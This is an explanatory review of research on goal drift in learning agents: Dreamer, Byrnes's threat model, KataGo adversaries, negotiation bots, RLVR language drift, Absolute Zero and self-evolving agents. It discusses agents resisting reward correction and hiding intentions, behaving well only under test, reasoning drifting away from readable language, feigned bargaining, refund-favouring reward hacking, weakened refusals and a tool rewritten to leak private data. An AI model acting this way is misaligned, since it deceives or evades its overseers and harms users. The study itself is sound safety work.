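These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the agent maximises the objective it was given, which a trained network may not do. Finally, the causal diagrams behind the analysis can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present.

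### Agents with learned rewards

At first sight, Dreamer resembles the agent that ignores later changes. The same fixed reward head scores all 16 steps of an imagined rollout. The world model predicts the next situation in Minecraft or on a robot's track, not the next round of training. Imagined rollouts therefore can't include an engineer correcting the reward, and the policy gets no practice at preventing such a correction.

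However, the theory assumes that the agent can apply its present reward function to any imagined state. Dreamer can only predict the rewards it will receive, and the first three generations keep updating that prediction from experience. Suppose the delivery robot bumps into a switch that makes the scale send a reward of 1 at every step. The agent stores those rewards, the reward head learns to predict them, and imagined trips to the switch begin to score well. The robot then behaves like the standard agent, although it never planned to tamper with anything.

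A true current-reward agent would have judged the switch by the function it had before the bump. Engineers could get closer to this behavior by freezing the reward head, as Dreamer 4 does during imagined practice. But then the robot could no longer learn from real experience that the shelf in the side room earns nothing. Corrections and tampered rewards reach the agent through the same channel, so blocking one tends to block the other.

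The agent might also learn to avoid correction without any model of its own training. Suppose the engineers change the robot's reward function whenever it passes their office, and its old behaviour then gets less reward for a while. DreamerV3's critic trains partly on recorded rewards, so it could learn to assign a low value to the corridor outside the office. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the choice of algorithm matters. Q-learning, the method in Dyna-Q, updates towards the best action available in the next state, and may ignore later changes in behaviour. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may account for those changes. It is not known whether Dreamer would learn to avoid the office, but an engineer could test this in a small grid world.

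Learned models complicate Hibbard's proposal too. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose reward depends on its *belief state*, the model's internal summary of what is probably true. One model might encode 90% confidence that the parcel is in the tray as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the world had not changed. An agent that foresaw this could have an incentive to preserve its world model, and so to resist learning. The first three Dreamers avoid the mismatch by retraining the reward head along with the encoder, so they never have a fixed reward function to protect.

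### Byrnes and the "Era of Experience"

Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning model-based reinforcement learning agents, thinks more capable versions of these agents would be dangerous by default. He argued this in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) and again in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

Byrnes points out that a planner usually judges a plan with its learned value function, not the reward function. The actual reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and then corrects the value function for next time. This correction is enough for most mistakes, but it comes too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or to copy the agent to another computer.

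His main example is the many people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though it would feel good. In his terms, the brain's reward function would assign the drug a high value, but the learned value function assigns it a low one and determines the choice. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant or blocks the effect of opioids, which amounts to editing the reward function to match the value function.

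A person who refuses a drug because it would change their values is acting like the agent that walks around the user. Both judge the future by their present values and act to stop those values from changing. We approve when a person does this, but the agent would be resisting the engineer who wrote its reward function. The example shows that a learning system can behave this way. It also shows that the system must know roughly what a change would do to it, as people who refuse a drug do. A Dreamer agent has no comparable knowledge of its own training, but an agent that plans in the wider world might.

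Byrnes expects developers to miss the danger because their usual method works so well. They train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. He argues that this will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers' interventions as another obstacle to get around, perhaps by hiding its intentions.

One reply is that an agent that never stops learning keeps correcting itself. In the comments under *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes largely agrees, arguing that an unfamiliar action becomes familiar once the agent tries it. He makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. In the second case, an agent that expects correction to be bad may never find out otherwise, much as most of the agents in Sutton's maze never found the shortcut.

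His 2025 essay was a reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* by David Silver, who led the development of the game-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton. They predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. They want rewards to come from measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption, instead of human judgements made in advance. A neural network would combine these quantities to suit a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust the reward based on how satisfied users said they were, so a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of autonomous learning.

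Silver has applied this to the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. In a podcast, he suggested that a system attentive to human distress would change its reward as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports two further arguments from Silver and Sutton, that agents embedded in the world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and that slow processes such as medical studies would limit the pace of progress.

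Byrnes objects that an agent could exploit each of these rewards. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for satisfied users could pressure them into reporting satisfaction. Using feedback to weight a hundred measurements doesn't help if every possible weighting leads to dangerous behaviour. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, he attributes the problem partly to programmers writing reward functions in code rather than natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward function would be a neural network, but Byrnes expects that agents would still cheat a learned reward, in different ways.

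User feedback corresponds to the user who corrects the settings in the rocks and diamonds example, and whether it works depends on how the agent plans. An agent that maximises future satisfaction scores has a reason to manipulate the user. An agent that scores the future with today's combination of measurements, and expects feedback to change that combination, has a reason to avoid feedback. An agent accepts feedback without resisting only if it ignores later changes to the combination, and asks for feedback only if it treats the user's wishes as something to learn. Silver and Sutton don't specify which of these agents they would build, so their proposal isn't yet a solution.

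Byrnes's case also has gaps. He shows that an agent could abuse many simple rewards, but not that every reward in a large space would lead to disaster, and he offers no experiment on how soon an agent would discover plans that do this. His point about irreversible actions seems the hardest to answer, because even an agent that accepts every correction can do serious damage before the first one arrives.

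### Do world models make deception more likely?

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, claims more generally that agents with world models are more capable of goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and deception because they can simulate the consequences of their actions. Such an agent could in principle predict when it was being tested and behave well only then.

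This part of the paper relies on arguments from earlier literature. Parmar's own experiments concern a different risk, that an attacker might tamper with the agent's observations. One experiment disturbed a single observation in a small recurrent network with random weights. At the first step, the disturbance changed the network's internal state 2.26 times as much as it changed the state of a comparison model without memory. By the fifth step, the ratio had fallen to about 0.02. The ratio began at 0.65 in a randomised version of the network and at 0.026 in a test copy of DreamerV3. None of these experiments measured what an agent was pursuing or whether it behaved differently when it was being watched.

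Parmar acknowledges that nobody has directly demonstrated the claims about goals and deception in frontier world models. The paper includes a formula for deception, in which the agent behaves well if it thinks a test is likely enough and pursues its own goal otherwise. The formula describes what a deceptive agent would do, but it doesn't show that training with a world model produces one.

The argument is stronger for deception than for goal misgeneralisation. To behave well only during tests, an agent has to predict tests, and a richer model of the world would make that easier. But a model of Minecraft contains no evaluators, and Dreamer's policy normally acts without simulating anything. On misgeneralisation, Parmar argues that a world model may learn to predict things that merely accompany reward, such as the lighting or the presence of people. The CoinRun agents made the same kind of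 mistake without a world model, so showing that world models make it more common would require directly comparing agents with and without them.

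## Self-play in games and negotiation

Some agents can practise in simulation without learning a world model. The rules of chess or Go fit in a short program, so an agent can train in an exact copy of the game, but it still needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the other player is a copy of the agent, which may act as an opponent or a partner or, for some language models, set the tasks. The simulation then reproduces the game's rules exactly, but the copy may play differently from the other players it stands in for.

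How much self-play threatens goal stability depends on the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss and the rules decide who has won, so the stated goal can't drift, however long the agent practises alone. Idealised versions of self-play also converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against anyone. Real training only approximates these idealised versions, and in Go it left a large weakness that opponents could exploit.

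### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, has a network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations before each move. In self-play, the network learns to propose the moves the search favored and to predict who won.

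Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo:

1. They froze KataGo and had the adversary, which began with random weights, play against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves.
2. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not inspect its weights.
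3. It started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Later, KataGo also searched more deeply.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the adversary found a more serious weakness.

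The new adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with example games, explains that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the threat. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often does not indicate a loss until one move before the capture.

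This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

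The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

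None of this suggests that KataGo pursues anything other than winning. The reward and the rules were correct, but its network evaluates one kind of position very inaccurately. This is a failure of skill, though a much narrower one than the failure of the robot shuffling on the carpet.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the encirclement was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it used a slightly different encirclement to win 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

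In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, tried two other defences, and trained new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from prepared positions (December 2023 network) | Encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
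| Practice from more prepared positions (May 2024 network) | Encirclement with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Encirclement with a small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Encirclement with a long ring | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer network | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. In it, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture.

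In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, which was then trained further. With a modest amount of search, KataGo usually learned to beat every adversary it had met, but it did not reliably recognise variants that look almost the same to a human. Training on a few varied levels was enough to help in CoinRun, but the tests there placed the coin at random, while these adversaries were trained to find KataGo's remaining weaknesses.

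KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it played at about the level of top professionals. It had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

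The defences made attacks harder, but each failed against at least one newly trained adversary. The long-ring attack won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the win rate of the attack on the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 positions per move. The most recent KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. No comparable test of a later network seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains.

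### Why more self-play missed it

In Sutton's maze, real experience corrected errors that made a route look too good. Self-play can prevent this correction. When KataGo plays itself, the same network evaluates the ring for both sides. Because the network wrongly rates the ring as safe, the attacking side rarely tries to surround it, and few games reach the capture that would reveal the error.

More games between such players mostly give them practice in positions they already choose to enter. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration in this way. They think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness but haven't proved it, and a more general limitation of neural networks could also be responsible.

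Two remedies for this weakness seem promising. One is to train against a varied population of opponents, though this requires more computing power. The other is to use algorithms designed to approach an equilibrium, such as those that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues didn't test either.

Self-play can be very effective at finding flaws in a simulator, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment showed in 2019. One team of simulated figures hid behind movable boxes while another searched for them. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let figures propel themselves even when they weren't standing on the floor. The seekers were still pursuing their assigned goal, and the trick worked within the game. If the simulator had been meant to prepare robots for a real room, this would have been model exploitation,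 even though people wrote the simulator by hand.

### Negotiators that drifted away from English

In Go, an opponent's habits can't change what counts as a win, but a negotiator can succeed only if its partner understands it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained chatbots to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

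The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so Lewis and colleagues had them practise against each other with reinforcement learning, using the points each bot scored as its reward. When training updated both bots, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis's slides, *Deal of No Deal?*, include messages such as "i can i i everything else" and "balls have zero to me to me to me".

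The reward depended only on the deal, so the bots earned nothing extra for using English. If two bots changed their use of a phrase together, they could keep making deals in language that no person would have understood. Their goal of earning points had not drifted. Reward hacking is the closest match among the terms used for the delivery robot, because the designers wanted bots that could negotiate with people and the reward left that out.

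To remedy this, Lewis and colleagues trained only one bot and kept its partner fixed as the original model, which had been trained to imitate human negotiators. They also added one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement-learning updates. The trained bot still became slightly less human-like by their measure, but it could hold conversations with people.

The researchers described the drift and its solution in their paper, as did Facebook's blog post *Deal or no deal*. In the summer of 2017, however, newspapers presented the drift as a secret language. One headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and many reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear. A spokesperson told eWEEK, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers stopped the drift because it wasn't what they had set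 out to study. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

The story of the Facebook bots resurfaced in early 2026, when AI agents on the social network Moltbook appeared to ask for private channels. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains why the two cases differ. The Facebook bots changed their language because training rewarded successful deals. The networks behind the Moltbook agents were no longer learning, and were probably imitating science fiction and ordinary posts by people. Some of the viral screenshots were misleading, including one of a post that never existed.

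### A partner that gave in too easily

Keeping the partner fixed prevented the bots from drifting together, but the partner was in effect a learned model of a human negotiator, and the trained bot could exploit its errors. Some bots also planned by simulating the rest of the conversation for each of ten possible replies. The table shows average points, with failed negotiations counted as zero, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

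| Bot | Points with the simulated partner | Points with people | Deals with the simulated partner | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 88% | 77% |
| Imitation and planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 93% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 90% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94% | 57% |

With people, the bot that scored best in simulation scored 0.1 points lower than the bot that only imitated human negotiators. That difference could be due to chance, but it also completed far fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues found that the bots trained in simulation often just repeated a demand. The simulated partner tended to give in, whereas people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

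The bots also learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could "concede" it later. The reward didn't penalise this tactic, and it can also work on people, so it doesn't depend on an error in the simulated partner. A designer who wanted an honest negotiator would still call it reward hacking.

### Learning the wrong conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, so cooperation is valuable. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

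Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, an agent trained with human data did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but DORA also underperformed when it played alone against six agents trained with human data.

A likely explanation is that the game has several equilibria. Driving on either side of the road works if everyone uses the same side, but a driver who has practised only with left-driving copies of themselves will do badly where people drive on the right. Similarly, DORA may have learned a sound way to play with DORA that doesn't suit players with human habits. Unlike KataGo's weakness, this mismatch wouldn't disappear with perfect training, because self-play provides no information about which conventions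 people use.

Starting self-play from a policy that imitates people helps but isn't enough, because the agent can still move away from human conventions during training. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the agent instead pays a penalty throughout for leaving human-like play. Player i maximises

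ũᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ the other players' policies, and uᵢ the expected reward. The *anchor policy* τᵢ imitates human players, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. Once the search has converged, the agent chooses each move with a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the probability that people choose the move and Q(a) is its estimated value. The agent chooses B 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% of the time with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01.

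An earlier paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), had shown that the penalty does not have to weaken an agent. With λ = 0.1, its Diplomacy agent predicted human moves as accurately as the anchor policy did but scored much higher. The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, draws λ from a range of values when it plans, to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. It then plays with a low λ itself. It can therefore predict human-like behaviour from others while searching for the best response.

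In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games. Each game had one bot and six people, all anonymous.

The KL penalty in Diplomacy gives the agent information about human conventions that it can't discover through self-play. The KL penalties in Dreamer 4 and Kieto's battle game instead guard against a faulty world model, which isn't a concern in Diplomacy because its rules are exact.

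### Rewarded reasoning can drift without limit

A language model can drift from ordinary language even when it trains without a partner. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In the simplest version, a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. As in the negotiation experiment, the reward does not depend on wording, so the reasoning can drift from ordinary language, which can be a problem for people who monitor the model by reading it.

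Sullivan and Koller (October 2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over questions x of KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

where P gives the probability that a person would write each combination of reasoning and answer, and π gives the model's probability. They prove that rewarded training permits unlimited drift:

1. For each question, take the reasoning that a person would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct.
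2. Imagine a model that always writes exactly this. It earns the highest possible reward.
3. Mix this model with the starting model, gradually increasing its share. The expected reward never falls.
4. The probability of everything people normally write shrinks towards zero, so the drift grows without limit.

If the starting model wrote exactly as people do, the drift would be about 6.9 when its share had shrunk to a thousandth and about 13.8 when it had shrunk to a millionth.

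If the training loss never rises, as Sullivan and Koller assume, supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, has a finite limit. The assumption rules out a model that gives almost no probability to some text in the training distribution, because its loss would be higher than when it started. The limit can still be enormous, since it depends partly on the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and in the training distribution. If each word of a 100-word text were twice as likely in human language, that ratio would be about 10³⁰.

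The proofs rely on several other assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the lengths of questions, reasoning and answers are finite.
- The human distribution, the training distributions and the models give every possible text some probability, however small.
- For every question, the answers in the reward data are not all equally likely.
- The reward depends only on the final answer.
- A rewarded training run can be any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls.

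The last assumption is very permissive. Real training takes small steps and may favour solutions close to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller therefore state that rewarded training allows drift but doesn't by itself cause it. Lewis and colleagues' remedy mixes rewarded and supervised updates, so neither result applies directly to it.

A third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the best achievable reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that keeping reasoning readable may inevitably reduce performance, but the theorem is weaker than this suggests. Their measure of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning, and becomes infinite if a model never writes something that people sometimes write. A model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would have infinite drift, since people sometimes give wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift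 can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning followed by a correct answer would have changed its meaning.

The Diplomacy penalty avoids this problem by measuring KL divergence in the opposite direction, so an agent that always gives the same answer incurs only a small penalty if people often give that answer.

There is some practical evidence for a trade-off. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this mixing made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance.

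### Does a new kind of task cause the drift?

Sullivan and Koller also hypothesise, separately from the theorems, that drift tends to occur when a task is new to the model, because the model has to discover new behaviour and may discover new ways of writing along with it. They tested this by training three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems, using five rewarded runs and five supervised runs for each model.

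Before training, Qwen already produced the right answer about 61% of the time, though it often kept writing afterwards. Training with rewards raised its accuracy to 79%, largely by teaching it to stop. Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so the task was much newer to them.

To measure readability, Sullivan and Koller showed other language models the beginning of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses matched that answer less often after rewarded training than after supervised training, even when the two versions were about equally accurate. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

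This fits the hypothesis, but only one of the three models could already do the task, and Qwen may differ from the others in ways that matter more. Supervised training also used written solutions, which may have made the models' reasoning clearer than it was at the start, so the gap could partly reflect that improvement.

Llama and Gemma models trained with rewards in separate runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than those trained with supervision in separate runs. The runs compared used the same starting model and problems, and differed only in their random seeds. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, so even models with the same training may follow each other's reasoning poorly.

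## Language models that write their own exercises

Sullivan and Koller trained their models on school maths problems that people had written. A language model can also write its own problems and then solve them. The developers then no longer choose what the model practises, even if a program still checks its answers. The model may learn to set useless exercises, or the practice may change behaviour that the exercises don't involve, such as refusing harmful requests.

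### One model, two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained single models to write short coding exercises and solve them. Each exercise is built from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input is [3, 4, 6] and the output is 10. The model can practise on this in three ways:

- *Deduction*: given the program and the list, predict the output.
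- *Abduction*: given the program and the output, find a list that produces it. The list [10] would also be correct.
- *Induction*: given some inputs, their outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on inputs the model hasn't seen.

For the first two kinds, each round of training works like this:

1. As task-setter, the model looks at a few earlier exercises and writes a new program and input.
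2. Python runs the program to find the output. It rejects programs that crash, give different outputs on two runs or use certain risky software packages.
3. As solver, the model attempts the exercise several times.
4. Python checks the answers.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the network on its performance in both roles.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model wrote all the others.

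Checking answers by running Python provides a *ground-truth signal*, one whose correctness doesn't depend on the model's own predictions. A video world model can show a missed grasp as a success, but here a solver that wrongly predicts 13 gets no credit. This largely rules out model exploitation by the solver. The check doesn't measure whether an exercise was worth setting, so the task-setter needs a different reward.

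### What the task-setter earns

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the task-setter's reward is

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

With eight attempts per exercise, this gives:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Task-setter's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The task-setter also gets −1 for an invalid exercise. The model can't raise its reward as task-setter by deliberately failing as solver, because the solver is rewarded only for correct answers.

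Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as exercises of moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest rewards for those that the solver almost always fails. It also rewards the task-setter for failures that the solver can't learn from. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess which of eight values comes out. All eight of the solver's guesses fail about 34% of the time, but the task-setter still averages a reward of 0.53. That is slightly more than the 0.50 it receives for an exercise that the solver gets right half the time and could learn to get right every time. A task-setter that filled the training with exercises that can only be guessed would be hacking its reward, since the designers wanted exercises that teach something.

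Giving no reward for exercises the solver always fails also has a drawback. In self-play, KataGo rarely attacked its own weak point, so it didn't learn to defend it. Absolute Zero rewards its task-setter for finding the solver's weaknesses, but only partial ones. If the solver fails all eight attempts at an exercise, the task-setter gets no reward.

The task-setter's incentives seem to have mattered less than one might expect. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model write exercises and solve them, but trained it only as a solver. Its average score on coding and maths benchmarks rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained it in both roles. So about four fifths of the gain didn't depend on rewarding the task-setter.

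Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied the same system independently in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They sampled 800 deduction exercises from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder, as expected from the reward. They also tried a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. This seems closer to the stated aim, but it lowered the model's final accuracy by 2%.

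### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which occasionally produced worrying reasoning. In the passage they quote, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

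The passage is weak evidence about the model's goals. A task-setter gets more reward when the solver fails, so a sentence about outsmarting machines may just describe a difficult puzzle. Because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, odd sentences can also persist through training without helping the model get any reward.

A single passage can't show that self-training caused the problem either. We would need to compare how often the model wrote such things before training with how often it does so afterward, and with how often it does so after the same amount of practice on exercises written by people. Even a clear increase would only show that the model's writing had changed. To learn whether its goals had changed, we would have to test whether it acts differently, for instance by giving it a chance to sabotage a task.

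### Safety scores before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour more systematically. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement by an agent that has unintended and possibly harmful results. They gave harmful requests to four of the Absolute Zero models and to the models they were trained from. The first three columns show the percentage of responses that an automated judge rated as safe. The last column shows how often the models refused 160 requests to write malicious code, which only the coding models received.

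| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malware requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

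All 14 scores fell. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the malware requests to refusing one.

To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues ran the training again for 200 steps on the two smaller models and tested them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate fell gradually over the run, which suggests that many small changes caused the decline rather than one bad exercise.

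They also tested two systems that learn from tasks generated in other ways. One of them, AgentGen, trains an agent on planning tasks, and language models write both the tasks and their environments. The version they tested started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and its safe rate fell on a benchmark of 2,000 cases for agents.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer while a separate component sets it progressively harder tasks based on what it can already do. After self-training, the rate at which it completed something unsafe on 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though each type of risk had only about 14 tasks. The agent also carried out a request it had refused before self-training, which was to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media.

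### Lost refusals or a new goal?

Some of these changes may reflect greater skill. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more of what it starts will also finish more harmful tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because a judge also rated the agent's intentions unsafe more often in most categories.

The Absolute Zero models raise a similar problem because they started from base models, the raw versions that developers normally train further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A base model that rambles may get a "safe" rating because its answer is useless. The malware test is more informative because its judge distinguished clear refusals from irrelevant code, and it showed that the models did stop refusing.

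That still doesn't show that the models acquired a new goal. The tests measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, not whether it tried to cause harm unprompted. Losing the habit of refusing is enough to explain the results. This could count as goal drift in a broad sense if avoiding harm was part of what explained the model's earlier behaviour. But "weakened refusals" describes the evidence more precisely, especially for models that initially refused less than a third of the malware requests.

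It is also unclear whether writing its own exercises contributed to a model's decline. Shao and colleagues cite a finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. The obvious control would be to give the same starting model the same amount of reinforcement learning on coding exercises written by people. If its refusals fell as far, the self-written exercises would not explain the decline.

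Shao and colleagues ran two follow-up analyses on Absolute Zero, though neither provides this control. They first inspected the self-written exercises and solutions and found nothing explicitly harmful. They then used the correctly solved exercises for supervised training of the original seven-billion-parameter coding model. Its HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than after reinforcement learning, which had lowered it to 63.5%.

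This suggests that the task-setter's incentives aren't needed for the decline, since the supervised version had no task-setter to reward. But both versions learned from self-written exercises, so we can't tell from this result whether exercises written by people would have been safer. I suspect they would not have been much safer, but there was no control to test this.

Further training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour reversed some of the damage, raising the smaller general model's safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to its original 64.0%.

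### When only the notes change

In other experiments, Shao and colleagues changed an agent's memory without changing its network. They gave a coding agent called SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent) notes on strategies from its earlier programming tasks. With these notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the malware requests, compared with 99.4% without them. The comparison prompt was a single line, so adding a lot of text about completing programming tasks may explain some of the drop, regardless of who wrote the text. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

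In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to favour refunds. By round 60 its safety score had collapsed. This looks more like reward hacking than the refusal results do, because the agent pursued high ratings at the company's expense. But the network itself had not changed, and deleting the notes would restore the original agent, so we can't infer from these results what self-training does to a network.

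In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that Shao and colleagues showed an overall decline in safety without tying particular failures to self-evolution. An agent might have failed by chance or for some reason unrelated to its updates. SEABench therefore pairs each evolving agent with a copy that can't update itself. Both agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user. The evolving agent first completes five ordinary tasks and may revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. Das and colleagues then switch off its updates and give both agents five safety tests.

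In one case, the agent rewrote a tool that hid sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request. This change may save time on one task but leak private information on a later one.

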